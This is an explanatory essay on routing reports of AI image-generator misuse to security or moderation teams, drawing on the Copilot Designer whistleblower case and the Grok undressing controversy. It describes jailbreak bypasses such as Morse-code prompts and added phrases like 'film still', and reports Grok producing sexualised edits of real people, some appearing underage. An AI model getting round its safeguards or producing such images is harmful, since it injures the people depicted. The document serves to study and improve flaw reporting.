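# Should misuse of AI image generators be reported as a product defect or as a policy violation?

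## Two ways to handle a report about a generated image

An AI image generator makes a picture from a written request or alters one that the user supplies. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, said in *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) that its users make 4 billion images a week. Some generated images cause harm, and people who come across them, or who notice how easily the generator makes them, complain to the company that runs it.

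The picture may show a recognisable likeness of a real person, as in the explicit fake images of the singer Taylor Swift that spread online in January 2024. It may show an election event that never took place, such as poll workers tipping ballots into a skip. Or it may be a deceptive edit, a real photograph altered with AI so that it misleads about what happened, such as a photograph of a peaceful march with a pistol added to one marcher's hand.

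A report about a generated image can go to two different teams. A security team treats it as a fault in the product and tries to reproduce, rate and repair it, a process called vulnerability response. A moderation team treats it as a broken rule and removes the image or sanctions the user, which is called content moderation. Software companies and online platforms developed both procedures before image generators were widely used, and a report about a generated image can fall between them, as one did in December 2023 at one of the world's largest software companies.

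### The Jones report

Shane Jones, a principal software engineering lead at Microsoft, had been testing DALL-E 3 on his own initiative. DALL-E 3 is OpenAI's image model, which Microsoft also used in its own generator, Copilot Designer. Around the start of December, Jones found what he described as a vulnerability, a way to bypass some of the guardrails that keep the model from making harmful images.

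Jones reported the problem to his managers on 1 December 2023, and they told him to file it in Report It Now, Microsoft's internal system for security incidents. The team that handled the report replied the same day. According to the text Jones gave to GeekWire, a technology news site, the team wrote that it monitored Microsoft's corporate network and user accounts for threats, that the problem he reported did not seem to affect either, and that he should send feedback through OpenAI's website. The team then closed the case.

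Jones sent the details to OpenAI on 9 December and says he heard nothing. On 14 December he published an open letter on LinkedIn urging OpenAI's board to withdraw DALL-E 3. His manager soon told him that Microsoft's legal department wanted him to delete the post, and he did. He says the lawyers never explained why. On 30 January 2024 he wrote to two US senators, a congressman and the attorney general of Washington State. The Swift images had appeared the week before. The news site 404 Media had reported that the Telegram group where they originated commonly used a Microsoft image tool, among others. Jones called the images an example of the abuse he had worried about.

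Both companies then replied publicly. Microsoft said it had investigated the report and found that his techniques did not bypass the safety filters in any of its image products. It also said one of its senior product leaders had passed his feedback to OpenAI. OpenAI said it had investigated as soon as it received the report, and that the technique did not bypass its safety systems.

Outsiders can't easily tell who was right, since neither statement describes the technique or the test. The two sides may also have been looking at different things, because several products can use the same model. Jones told the Associated Press that people using DALL-E 3 through ChatGPT would not get the same harmful pictures as people using Copilot Designer, because each company added its own safeguards (O'Brien, 2024, *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*).

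By the spring, much of Jones's complaint did not involve a bypass. On 6 March he sent Microsoft's board a letter, *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns* (2024), with his earlier letters attached. In it he described typing only the words "car accident" into Copilot Designer and getting, among other things, an image of a woman in her underwear kneeling in front of the car. A finding that his December technique failed to defeat the filters, even if correct, does not address that result.

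Jones's complaint about procedure in the same letter matters more here than the dispute over the technique. He wrote that Microsoft had a robust system for security threats, but for concerns about AI content it had an email alias that led to five employees. People who reported concerns there got no tracking number or promised response time. A senior leader for Copilot Designer told him that concerns about the product sent to that address were not forwarded to the product team. This is one employee's account, but it is specific and consistent with the same-day closure in December.

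Microsoft never withdrew Copilot Designer. *Shane Jones*, a case study by AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, records that some prompts like Jones's no longer worked when people tried them later. It also records that OpenAI eventually met him and publicly thanked him for a different discovery, that a request in Morse code could produce pictures the system would have refused in plain English.

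### Where the safeguards sit

In a report, a safeguard (loosely, a "guardrail") means any measure that stops the generator from making or releasing a forbidden image. Modern products use several in sequence. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a safety document from September 2026, describes one such arrangement in some detail. The request for the picture of poll workers and the skip can serve as the test.

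The earliest safeguard is to filter the training data, the pictures and captions from which the model learns, before training begins. OpenAI told GeekWire that, for DALL-E 3, it had tried to remove the most graphic sexual and violent material. Filtering probably helps less with political fakes, because a model can learn from harmless pictures what a ballot box, a skip and a man in a high-visibility vest look like, then combine them into a false scene.

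Next, the system can refuse a request before it reaches the image model, because users of a product like ChatGPT write to a chat model first. OpenAI said that, with DALL-E 3, ChatGPT declined requests that asked for a public figure by name. In the newer product, a language model checks each request against the company's policies before the image model receives it.

Behind that is a prompt filter, a classifier (a model that sorts prompts or images into allowed and forbidden). In the kind of product released since 2025, it checks both the user's words and any uploaded photograph. OpenAI's system considers the two together to catch malicious edits. It needs both because "put a pistol in his hand" is an ordinary instruction for a film poster but a dangerous one for a news photograph.

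An output filter then checks the finished picture before the user sees it, and withholds it if it classifies the picture as breaking the rules. This is the last point at which the product can block the picture of the poll workers.

The provenance mark comes last and records where the picture came from, either in data attached to the file or in a signal hidden in the picture. OpenAI uses both Content Credentials, which are signed data attached to the file under an industry standard called C2PA, and SynthID, an invisible watermark developed by Google DeepMind and embedded in the picture itself. A viewer with the right tool may learn from either that a machine made the image, but neither stops the image from being released.

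"DALL-E 3 did this" is an incomplete description in a report, since the fault may lie in a layer that exists in one product and not in another. A filter does a moderator's job, because it decides whether a single picture breaks the rules. It is also a component that engineers built, and it lets some forbidden images through even in OpenAI's own tests. When a filter passes a picture it should have stopped, the event can accurately be called either a wrong moderation decision or a broken part. Much of the disagreement about where reports belong arises because both descriptions are true.

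### How vulnerability response works

The people who handle a vulnerability report want to know what in the product allowed the problem. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has helped set the norms for this work. Its *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* adapts an international standard into a common sequence. Somebody discovers a fault and reports it, and the maker confirms it and ranks it against other reported faults. Engineers then prepare and test a fix, the public learns of the fault and the fix, and the fix is installed on the systems in use.

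Microsoft's *Report an issue and submission guidelines* ask the reporter for the product and version, or the web address of an online service, step-by-step instructions for reproducing the problem, a working demonstration, and an explanation of how an attacker could use it. The reporter should hear back within one business day. Microsoft then triages, or initially sorts, the report, which it says typically takes up to two business days in the United States. A report that passes triage gets a case number and a case manager, whom the reporter can write to.

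Engineers next try to reproduce the fault. Microsoft allows between a few days and two weeks for this, and the case manager may ask the reporter questions. If the engineers succeed, they rate the fault's severity. Only faults rated "important" or "critical" go to the product's engineers for repair. Microsoft closes the case if the rating is "low" or "moderate", or if it regards the behaviour as by design. The reporter's page then shows the word "Complete", which Microsoft warns "does NOT indicate that the reported vulnerability has been fixed".

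When a fix is released, the case manager tells the reporter. The reporter may then discuss the fault publicly, gets credit on an acknowledgements page, and may get money if the fault falls within the published scope of a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting faults. In CERT/CC's scheme, the reporter also confirms that the fix works.

When two people report different symptoms that need the same repair, Microsoft marks the later case as a duplicate. It still keeps that reporter informed and gives them credit, but the engineers do the work only once. By this logic, ten fake pictures that came through the same hole in a filter would count as one case.

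A report gets this attention only if it passes triage, and the published rule in force when Jones reported was not encouraging. Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* set out in August 2023 which AI faults the company's security response centre would accept. If someone manipulated a model and only that person saw the manipulated response, the fault was out of scope. Researchers were to send it to the product's feedback channel, like any other bug with no security consequences.

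The desk that closed Jones's case gave as its reason that no Microsoft network or account seemed to be involved, and did not cite this rule. But the response centre would probably have turned him away too. The rule treats a response that only the attacker sees as one that can hurt only the attacker. That is sensible for much of what security teams deal with, since a man who gets a chatbot to insult him has not breached anyone's defences. The rule fails for a forged picture because the person who tricks the generator, though the only one to see the result at first, can post it a minute later. This harms the woman in the picture, who may never have used the product.

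### How content moderation works

A moderator asks whether a particular image or user broke a rule. OpenAI, for example, lets anyone report a conversation, a shared link or a single response through a web form, and also offers ways to report from inside the product. On its *Report content* form, a person who believes the material is illegal should explain why, naming the law if possible, and must confirm that the report is truthful and made in good faith. The form does not require instructions for reproducing the image.

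According to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, automated systems and a trained team check what comes in against the company's terms and policies. If they find a violation, they choose a sanction. OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation* lists the factors they weigh: legal requirements, how serious the violation is, and whether the user has done such things before. Security engineers rating a flaw in a filter have no reason to consider the record of the person who exploited it.

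In the newer version of OpenAI's page, online in August 2026, the sanctions start with a warning. The company can also block the sharing of a piece of content or keep it out of search results. The most severe sanction is closing the account. For violence, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* also describes banning the person's other accounts and taking steps to stop them from opening new ones.

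The case ends with a decision about the content or the user, followed by an appeal if the user brings one. The reporter learns much less than in vulnerability response. On its reporting form, OpenAI promises to confirm that it received the report and, if it acts, to notify the content's owner. There is no case manager, and nobody asks the reporter to check that the generator has stopped making such pictures, because this process doesn't commit anyone to stopping it.

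However, a report about content can lead to a change in the product. OpenAI says that its Model Quality team may review some reported content and apply filters or other mitigations. Its example is keeping ChatGPT from relying on unreliable websites, which is quite different from forged photographs.

European law also handles reports one item at a time. Under the Digital Services Act, the European Union's main law on online platforms, people can notify a hosting company of illegal content. Article 16, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, provides that a sufficiently clear notice gives the company knowledge of the "specific item of information" reported. The company must also tell the notifier what it decided, which OpenAI's general form does not promise. Crowell's *Notice and Action Mechanisms in the DSA* (2024) explains that users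 can challenge a decision to restrict their content. The law thus protects both the person who complains and the person complained about, but its procedure is designed for disputes between people, not for faults such as a badly trained classifier.

Moderators can address two problems that repairing a filter does not, at least within their own service. They can act on a picture that already exists and on a user who will look for another way around the filter. OpenAI, for example, can close an account, but it cannot delete a post on another company's social network. After the Swift images spread, Microsoft announced both a repair and a sanction. According to AIWI, it blocked particular prompts and said it would suspend users who kept trying them.

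### Flaw, hazard, vulnerability and incident

Jones called his discovery a vulnerability, but the staff who received it evidently did not think it was one in the sense relevant to their work. The term is unsettled enough that both could be using it correctly. The most useful published definitions are in *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which put them together for a common form that people could use to report AI problems to many companies at once.

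Their broadest term, *flaw*, covers any conditions or behaviours that allow someone or something to violate an explicit or implied policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects of the system. A flaw need not involve bad intent or have hurt anyone yet. The image of the woman in front of the car is evidence of a flaw if one accepts that a product Microsoft advertised for everyone had at least an implied policy against generating such an image.

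An *incident* is a real event that has already resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation. The spread of the Swift images was an incident. Because a policy violation is enough, the definition, read literally, also covers a forbidden picture that a tester makes once and deletes, though most people would hesitate to call that an incident.

The paper defines both *hazard* and *vulnerability* as "a set of conditions that may lead to an incident". Safety engineers, who work on things like aircraft and chemical plants, say hazard. Security professionals say vulnerability, and they usually mean a flaw that an adversary can exploit to cause harm. The "car accident" case fits poorly in a security queue because the user wanted a picture of a car accident and wasn't trying to exploit a flaw.

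Longpre and colleagues tried to avoid the problem of vocabulary by building a form that asks about facts. It asks whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intent could use it. It also asks whether the report involves sexual imagery of children, real or synthetic. If the reporter answers yes, the form stops the ordinary submission and directs them to the proper authorities, since even possessing the evidence can be a crime. The questions about harm and intent are independent, so a flaw that people are already using to make fake nudes of a singer gets a yes to both, as a vulnerability that has led to incidents.

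Companies mostly make the reporter choose which kind of report to file. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems, including two from OpenAI. They class OpenAI's content form as a safety incident form, and it sorts reports by the harm done. OpenAI's other form runs through Bugcrowd, a company that manages bug reports for its clients. They class it as a vulnerability form, and it sorts reports by the type of flaw. They also found that more than one of OpenAI's options may cover the same category of problem, and that many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know the company's reporting channels existed.

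## Deciding whether a report describes a defect

Most companies leave the reporter to choose which form to use, so a reporter needs to know what each company will accept as a defect. Google and OpenAI have both excluded most bypasses, which they call jailbreaks, from their bug bounties. A bypass is a request worded or arranged so that the model makes something its safeguards should have stopped. Some AI and security researchers think companies should handle these failures much as they handle software vulnerabilities. Both sides wrote about AI products in general, and some of their arguments lead to different conclusions for image generators, where the person harmed is usually not the user.

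### The case against the defect route

Google (2023), in *Google's reward criteria for reporting bugs in AI products*, ruled out rewards for producing forbidden, misleading or false content "in your own session". Many of the attacks it would pay for affected someone else, such as a hidden instruction that altered a victim's account. It said its AI products already had a separate channel for complaints about content. It also excluded harmful uses that other tools already make possible, which for images would presumably cover anything a competent person could do in a photo editor.

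Google kept the exclusion when it launched a dedicated bounty for AI products in October 2025, and explained it more fully. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* quotes the company as saying that a reward programme is not "the right format for addressing content-related issues". The programme is meant to attract reports of security and abuse problems and pay for them promptly. *How we're securing the AI frontier*, by two Google vice presidents (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025), adds a practical reason. The feedback button inside a product records details such as the model version and the user's context, which the safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour and carry out "long-term, model-wide safety training". On this view, the remedy for a bad picture is to change how the model behaves generally. A patch for one picture would not do that, so engineers would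 look for trends across many reports.

According to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*, Google's security managers admitted that the scope of the AI rewards "wasn't always clear" and asked people to keep reporting bypasses through the feedback button. Google has clarified its position since 2023 but hasn't changed it much. In June 2026, Longpre and colleagues found that Google still directed content violations to separate channels.

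OpenAI began with a similar policy and has since moved further from it. *OpenAI will pay you to join its 'bug bounty program'* (Pringle, 2023) reported that the company's first bounty, opened in April 2023, excluded incorrect and malicious content. OpenAI promised credit only for a unique vulnerability that led to "a code or configuration change". A report about a model's general tendencies could hardly meet that condition.

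On 25 March 2026, OpenAI opened a second bug bounty, this one for safety and abuse problems that are not security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026, *Introducing the OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty program*). Bypasses in general remained out of scope, but OpenAI said it might reward, case by case, a flaw that opened a direct path to user harm and had "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The top reward was $7,500, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

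OpenAI now pays researchers for bypasses related to biological risks. On 9 July 2026, it turned its bounty for these risks into an ongoing private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026, *OpenAI Bio Bug Bounty*). To earn it, a researcher must find a universal bypass, a technique that defeats an entire challenge the company has set in advance. The largest sums are still for conventional security work. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes OpenAI's increase to its security bounties in November.

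One practical objection to treating misuse as a defect is that duplicate reports are hard to recognise. With ordinary software, an engineer can usually read the code and tell whether one repair would fix two reported faults. But if one user gets a fake picture of a mayor by misspelling her name, and another gets one by describing her face, nobody can tell from the pictures whether a single change would stop both.

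Users may also never run out of bypasses, because they can always reword a request, translate it or split it into steps. A company that opened a case for every wording might never clear the queue. Google had a similar problem with its bounty for open-source software, which stopped accepting product vulnerability reports on 1 October 2026 after a sharp rise in automated submissions (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). Google said the "vast majority" of them were invalid. Some earlier AI-written reports had described real coding mistakes in parts of a program that never run. An engineer can at least check whether the code runs, but a claim that a generator "tends" to make forbidden pictures takes longer to test.

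The same prompt can produce a forbidden picture in one run and ten harmless ones in later runs, and neither result shows whether the fault will recur. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes OpenAI's rules as requiring the researcher to show that a result "is not a one-off fluke". The essay also quotes OpenAI's reason for excluding disallowed content, that such cases are "complex and not addressable through traditional security fixes".

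### The case for it

Advocates of the defect route concede that single errors prove little. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, compare the problem to a spam filter. Everyone expects the filter to miss some messages, so a report of one missed message is of little use, and even thousands of such reports might not change how the filter works. A report describing an easy way around the filter is valuable, because the filter's makers may have to do more than add examples to the training data. The paper also allows that some failures are so unacceptable that one is enough, which would presumably include generating a sexual image of a child.

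Their remedy is a procedure modelled on vulnerability response, but with a different test for what counts as a flaw. They define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the "defined intent and scope" of the model's design, so the company first has to write down what its system is for and what it will not do. In one sample statement, the company promises that its image generator's pictures will be "safe for work, safe for children, and free of demographic bias". A reporter submits requests and the resulting pictures, and argues that the pictures contradict the statement. The company checks that the samples support the claim and then decides whether they show a flaw.

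Cattell and colleagues propose that if the company rejects a report, the reporter can appeal to an independent panel. The panel could look at confidential data that the company would not show the reporter. They want this because the company is sometimes the only party able to verify the problem, and they think it should not then be the only judge of it. Such a panel might have settled whether Shane Jones's technique got past the filters.

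Once the company acknowledges a flaw, it keeps the samples and reruns them periodically, because a problem that engineers fix in one version can return in the next. Content moderation has no such step, so after a moderator removes a fake picture, the filter that let it through is unchanged.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is a position paper that makes a broader proposal, drawing heavily on the experience of software security. Its 34 authors included specialists in law, software security and machine learning, and people affiliated with Google and Microsoft took part. The paper recommends a standard report with rules of conduct for researchers, disclosure programmes with a broad scope and legal protection, and better ways to pass reports to everyone affected.

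Longpre and Appel's own summary of *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* starts from the point that a company can't fix a flaw that nobody reports. They name non-consensual intimate imagery as one of the harms that AI systems already cause. Their standard report would record the system, the time, the steps that reproduce the flaw and the policy it violates. For a flaw in what a model produces, they recommend adding how often the bad output appears for relevant prompts, which directly answers the objection that a bad output may be a fluke.

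They also argue that similar systems often share the same flaws, so a researcher who tells only one developer leaves the others uninformed. They propose a coordination centre that would send a report to every affected company and delay publication while engineers work on a fix. The delay matters more when several products share a flaw, because publishing a bypass that one company has fixed may give users a method that still works on the others.

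People who report flaws also want protection and an answer. A provider's terms may forbid "reverse engineering" or automated data collection, which, if read broadly, can deter well-meaning researchers. Longpre and Appel want companies to promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith and follow the rules. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), an article from the university's institute for human-centred AI, also calls for protection from punitive account bans. It says reporters now choose between a discreet email that gets no response and a public shaming on social media. Jones tried something close to both. A better channel would let the reporter stay in contact, anonymously if necessary, while the company reproduces and repairs the flaw.

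### How the arguments hold up for pictures

Google's own-session rule has the same weakness as the Microsoft rule in force when Jones reported, because a fake picture does its harm after it leaves the session. The rule suits some images, such as a gory monster that a user tricks a generator into drawing and never shares. To test whether the rule fits, a reporter can ask whether the picture depicts, or could mislead, anyone except the user.

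The argument that other tools can produce the same image is stronger than it looks. A skilled editor could have put a pistol in a marcher's hand decades before image generators existed. If a free phone app can make the same edit just as easily, a failure in one generator adds little to the danger, and an engineer could reasonably rate it as less severe. But a lower severity rating doesn't show that the filter worked.

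Google's preference for the feedback button makes sense for a tester, or for a user who asked for one thing and got another, but much less for the woman in the picture, who may have first seen the image on a colleague's phone. She has no session, so she has no button to press, and she can't supply the model version or the context that Google's safety teams say they need. Unless she knows the user, only the provider can find the request that produced the image.

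The claim that remedies come from trends and not patches is true of some image failures. The picture that Jones got from the words "car accident" suggests a tendency in the model, which blocking one phrase would not fix. Other failures lie in a prompt filter or an output filter, which engineers can adjust without retraining the image model. Microsoft blocked particular prompts after the Swift images spread. Regardless of how long those blocks lasted, they were configuration changes, the kind of change OpenAI asked for in 2023. Finding a trend also requires someone to count the cases that came through the same gap, and a moderator who closes them one at a time has no particular reason to do that.

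Duplicate reports are a problem mainly when people are paid for them, because bounty programs have to establish who found a fault first and whether the next report is new. A repair team can tolerate more uncertainty. It can group reports by the rule broken and the safeguard that seems to have failed, try a fix, and rerun all the samples to see which ones it stops.

The endless supply of bypasses is a real obstacle if a company counts each wording as a separate defect. OpenAI's biology programme avoids this by specifying the outcome in advance and paying for a technique that achieves it. An image provider could similarly list twenty pictures that its generator must never make, using consenting models or invented people wherever a likeness would cause harm, and ask researchers for a single method that produces them all. Google responded to the flood of automated reports by demanding stronger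 proof, dropping some lower rewards and then suspending part of its programme while it reworked the rules. The number of false reports had no bearing on whether a faulty line of code was a defect.

An image generator may refuse a request on one run and fulfil it on the next. This variation is a stronger objection to using a standard designed for text than to calling the failure a defect. OpenAI's March 2026 programme requires an attack that hijacks a user's AI agent to work at least half the time. That attacker may get only one chance with each victim, but someone who wants a fake photograph can keep trying and publish the one success. If a forbidden request gets through one time in twenty, and each attempt is independent, a user has a 64 per cent chance of getting the picture within twenty attempts and a 95 per cent chance within sixty. The Effective Altruism Forum essay objects to the 50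 per cent threshold in general, because a flaw can do substantial damage even if it works only once. For images the objection seems right, unless the provider reliably stops people who keep trying.

Some errors are still to be expected, though. Suppose, with invented figures, that a generator receives 400,000 forbidden requests a week and stops 99.9 per cent of them, which leaves 400 forbidden pictures released. Engineers learn almost nothing new from a report that contains one of those pictures, however much it hurts the person in it. If the report shows that adding "film still" to the request gets the picture through three times in ten, they have something to repair.

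The advocates' arguments are also somewhat too broad. Flaws may well carry over between image generators that learned from similar pictures, but the filters around them differ, as those around DALL-E 3 did between Copilot Designer and ChatGPT. A reporter who finds a fault in one generator has good reason to suggest that other providers test for it, but should not claim that their generators share it.

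People who test image generators also have less legal protection than people who test ordinary software. Testing whether a generator will produce forbidden likenesses can involve making them. A provider can promise not to sue the tester or close the account, but the promise binds only the provider, so it gives the tester no defence against a complaint from the person depicted or a law that forbids making the image.

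On balance, Google and OpenAI have good reasons not to pay for every bypass and to ask a researcher for more than one picture, but those reasons don't justify leaving a repeatable failure with a team that can only remove the resulting images.

### When the rules permit the picture

Cattell and colleagues judge a flaw against what the company says its system is for. This gives the reporter a firm basis for an argument, but it also lets a company reduce its flaws by promising less. If two generators made the same fake photograph of a minister asleep in parliament, only the one whose provider forbids such pictures would have a flaw.

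A *safeguard failure* occurs when the product makes an image that its provider's rules forbid. A *policy gap* exists when the product makes a harmful image that those rules do not forbid. The same image, causing the same harm, could be either, depending on the provider's rules. To report a safeguard failure, the reporter needs only to show that the product made the image, because the provider has already decided that it should not exist. With a policy gap, the provider has either not decided whether to forbid the image or has decided to permit it. An engineer who reproduces the image will correctly find that the product is working as designed, and a moderator will correctly find no violation, so the reporter will need to persuade whoever writes the rules.

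Cattell and colleagues propose a "Common Use" clause for some of these cases. A company would add a use to its published scope once enough people had taken it up, even if the company never intended it. When a report fell outside the stated intent but concerned such a use, the panel would weigh how severe and widespread the harm was, and consult the company about technical limits. It could then recommend accepting the report, rewriting the statement of scope, adopting temporary protections or telling the public. The clause would help with a popular practice such as editing photographs of politicians, but probably less with a rare and vicious use, which might never become common enough to qualify.

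### Three questions for sorting a report

A reporter, or the person who triages reports for a provider, can sort most cases by asking the following:

1. Is the image circulating and harming someone now? If so, request its removal.
2. Did the product break its provider's own rule, and does it do so again? If so, file a defect report.
3. Does the rule permit the image? If so, challenge the policy.

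The reporter should ask the service hosting the picture to remove it without waiting for an investigation, because the picture keeps spreading in the meantime. If the reporter knows which generator made it, they should also send a request to that provider, which can act against the user's account. Before sending either request, the reporter should save the picture, its address and the time, since removal takes away evidence that the engineers will want. But nobody should copy sexual imagery of a child as evidence or try to reproduce it. Anyone who finds it should report it straight to the proper authorities.

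A defect report needs to quote the rule and give the date the reporter read it, because providers revise their policies. It also needs some sign that the failure recurs. If several attempts fail to reproduce it, the provider may have fixed the fault, the original may have been a rare error, or the reporter may not have matched the original request. Moderators can then handle the picture as a single case, though the provider should still count it in case others like it arrive. A person who appears in a fake picture shouldn't have to do any testing. She can send what she has, and the provider can try to reproduce the failure, since it may still have a record of the request.

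Some rules are too vague for a reporter to tell whether an image shows a failure to enforce the rule or a gap in the rule itself. A ban on "harassing" images may or may not cover a picture of a teacher dressed as a clown. It is sensible to file the defect report anyway and add that the reporter objects to the rule if the provider considers the picture permitted. If the provider closes the case as "by design", the reporter knows that the picture is permitted and can take the objection to the people responsible for the policy.

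A single event can call for removing a picture, reporting a defect in the product, and challenging a policy rule, though any one of the three can be at fault without the others.

### An invented report

Suppose Larkspur, an imaginary generator, lets people edit photographs they upload. A local newspaper has published a photograph of a councillor, Helen Marsh, shaking hands with a builder at the opening of a playground. A user uploads it and asks Larkspur to put an envelope of banknotes in her hand. He posts the result in the town's discussion group four days before the council votes on the builder's next project. He also posts an edit of another photograph, in which Marsh appears to be asleep at a council meeting. When a neighbour asks how he did it, he names Larkspur and pastes in his prompt.

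Marsh's assistant sees the posts. Both pictures are circulating and people are already calling Marsh corrupt, so the assistant first tries to get the pictures removed. She saves them and the user's explanation, notes the posts' addresses and times, and reports both posts to the social network. She also reports the user to Larkspur. The network removes the picture with the envelope but leaves the other because its moderator considers it a joke. Larkspur closes the user's account. By then people have copied the envelope picture into three other groups, and the assistant has to report those copies separately.

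She then reads Larkspur's rules, which forbid edits that show a real person committing a crime. The envelope picture plainly breaks that rule. To test whether Larkspur will do it again without creating more fakes of Marsh, she photographs two colleagues shaking hands, with their permission. She submits the photograph with the user's words ten times. Larkspur refuses seven times and adds the envelope three times. Her defect report contains the photograph, the exact words, the date, the product version, all ten results and the rule.

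Ten attempts are too few to give a reliable rate, but they show that the failure recurs. If Larkspur had refused all ten, the assistant would have learned less than she might think, because a filter can treat a councillor's face differently from a colleague's. In that case, she should still have sent the report and asked Larkspur to check its record of the original request.

The assistant takes the sleeping picture to Larkspur's policy team instead, because she has found no fault for an engineer to repair. Larkspur's rules permit humorous edits of public officials without a label, and the same edit works every time she tries it on a colleague's photograph. She sends the team comments from residents who mistook the picture for a news photograph, and asks the company to require a visible label on such edits. Larkspur might refuse, and wanting to leave room for political satire would be a respectable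 reason.

The assistant includes each report's reference number in the others. The removal requests end when the copies have been taken down, and the policy challenge ends when Larkspur gives her a decision. The defect report stays open until engineers have changed the filter and repeated her test, even if the envelope picture disappeared from the town's groups weeks earlier.

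## Reports about the likeness of a real person

Helen Marsh's assistant had to deal with one company that made the fake pictures and another that hosted them. On X, formerly Twitter, the same business does both, because Elon Musk owns X and xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok. At the end of 2025, a user could reply to a stranger's photograph and ask Grok to alter it, and the altered picture would appear publicly beneath the original. The people in those photographs could complain about both the hosted picture and the product that made it, but X at first responded only as a host.

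### What Grok did, and how often

In August 2025, xAI introduced a "spicy mode" that let people make adult content on Grok's website. On X, users increasingly asked Grok to undress people, with requests as plain as "put her in a bikini". The practice escalated through December, according to the timeline in *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief by the European non-profit AI Forensics. In *Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images*, Chan (2026) reported for the Associated Press that Grok was still granting requests for "a transparent bikini" on 6 January.

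AI Forensics collected 20,000 images that Grok's account posted on X between 25 December and 1 January, without filtering them by subject. It found people in minimal clothing in 53 per cent of the images, and 81 per cent of those people were women. Public figures appeared in 6 per cent of the images. There were more than 350 of these figures, a third of them politicians. About 400 images (2 per cent) showed someone who looked under 18, though not always in minimal clothing. Chan gives a narrower count from the same research, of 30 images showing young or very young women or girls in bikinis or transparent clothes.

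Nobody selected the images by subject, so these shares probably represent Grok's public output that week fairly. Larger totals have also circulated. CTV News' *US enforces law to crack down on sexual deepfakes* repeats researchers' estimate of three million sexualised images in a few days. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, reports at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. Neither article explains how its figure was calculated, and Vergnolle's uses a legal category. According to Hendrix and Jahangir (2026), in *Tracking Regulator Responses to the Grok 'Undressing' Controversy*, Australia's online safety regulator had reviewed some Grok images as possible child exploitation by mid-January and found that they did not meet the legal threshold. The regulator saw only what people sent it, so this doesn't refute Vergnolle's figure, but a count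 of images that look like sexualised children may well exceed a count of illegal ones.

Two other findings matter more for deciding where a report belongs. AI Forensics found that 95 per cent of the posts mentioning Grok were replies to other people's posts, so the person in the picture was often not the person asking for it. It also found that simple requests were enough to get these images.

### Blaming the user, then changing the product

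On 3 January, Musk wrote that people who made illegal content with Grok would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". X's safety account repeated the comment and said that X removes such material, permanently suspends accounts and works with the police, all of which are moderation measures. xAI's terms of service similarly stated that users "own and are responsible for" what they generate.

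The position has some merit, since a person typed every request and some of those people committed crimes. Techdirt, a technology news site, reported in July that police had arrested several people for making child abuse images with Grok, in some cases after X had alerted the US clearing house for such reports. xAI also sued a user that month over images made with Grok, while defending lawsuits over alleged defects in Grok itself. But the comparison with uploading leaves out X's part, because an uploaded forgery comes from elsewhere, while here the company's own product made the picture and could make another for the next user.

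On 9 January, X limited image generation to paying subscribers. AI Forensics found that verified users accounted for 22 per cent of the images before the change and nearly all of them afterwards. The restriction reduced the number of people who could request images and may have made those users easier to trace, but it did not by itself stop Grok from making the images.

A few days later, the defence shifted to describing faults. A statement quoted by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) acknowledged that "adversarial hacking" of Grok's prompts might sometimes produce something unexpected, and promised, "we fix the bug immediately". AI Forensics had documented a different fault, in which users asked for a bikini without bypassing any safeguard.

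The clearest product fix came on 14 January, when X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. City AM's *Liz Kendall welcomes X’s Grok changes as Ofcom probe continues* reported that X had also blocked some functions in countries where the content is illegal.

The announcement also gave people filing reports a rule to quote. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, record that X already prohibited users from posting sexualised deepfakes (realistic AI fakes) of people who had not consented, so a nude edit broke a published rule even before January. A bikini edit was more arguable, and a moderator who found no violation might have read the rule correctly. After 14 January, a bikini edit was a safeguard failure wherever the new restriction applied.

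Governments were also divided over whom to pursue. India's technology ministry told X to act against offending users and to review Grok's "technical and governance framework". Malaysia's communications regulator announced on 3 January that it was investigating users. Eight days later, it restricted access to Grok until the company had effective safeguards. Indonesia had blocked Grok the day before. Ireland's communications minister said users were responsible, which the Irish Examiner described as a break with his government colleagues. Britain's data protection regulator is examining whether the companies built appropriate safeguards into Grok's design, according to *X marks the spot*, a briefing by the law firm Macfarlanes.

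### What later tests found

When AI Forensics sampled Grok's public images again on 13 and 14 January, the share showing people in minimal clothing had fallen from about half to below 10 per cent. AI Forensics concluded that X had put some safeguards in place. These probably predated the announcement of 14 January, which came at the end of the sampling period. The paywall may account for part of the fall, since paying users may ask for different pictures. To separate the two explanations, a tester would have to send the same requests before and after the change and count the refusals.

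The fix also varied across the product. Taylor Wessing noted reports that the restriction covered Grok's public replies on X but not the Grok assistant inside the same app. On the morning of 15 January, people in the UK, France and Belgium could reportedly still generate pictures of real people in swimwear. Grok Imagine, which xAI runs separately, was producing far more explicit material, including full nudity and sexual acts. AI Forensics examined 2,000 user conversations with Grok, most of which contained nudity or sexual activity, and found that on 20 January Grok could still make sexualised images of individuals.

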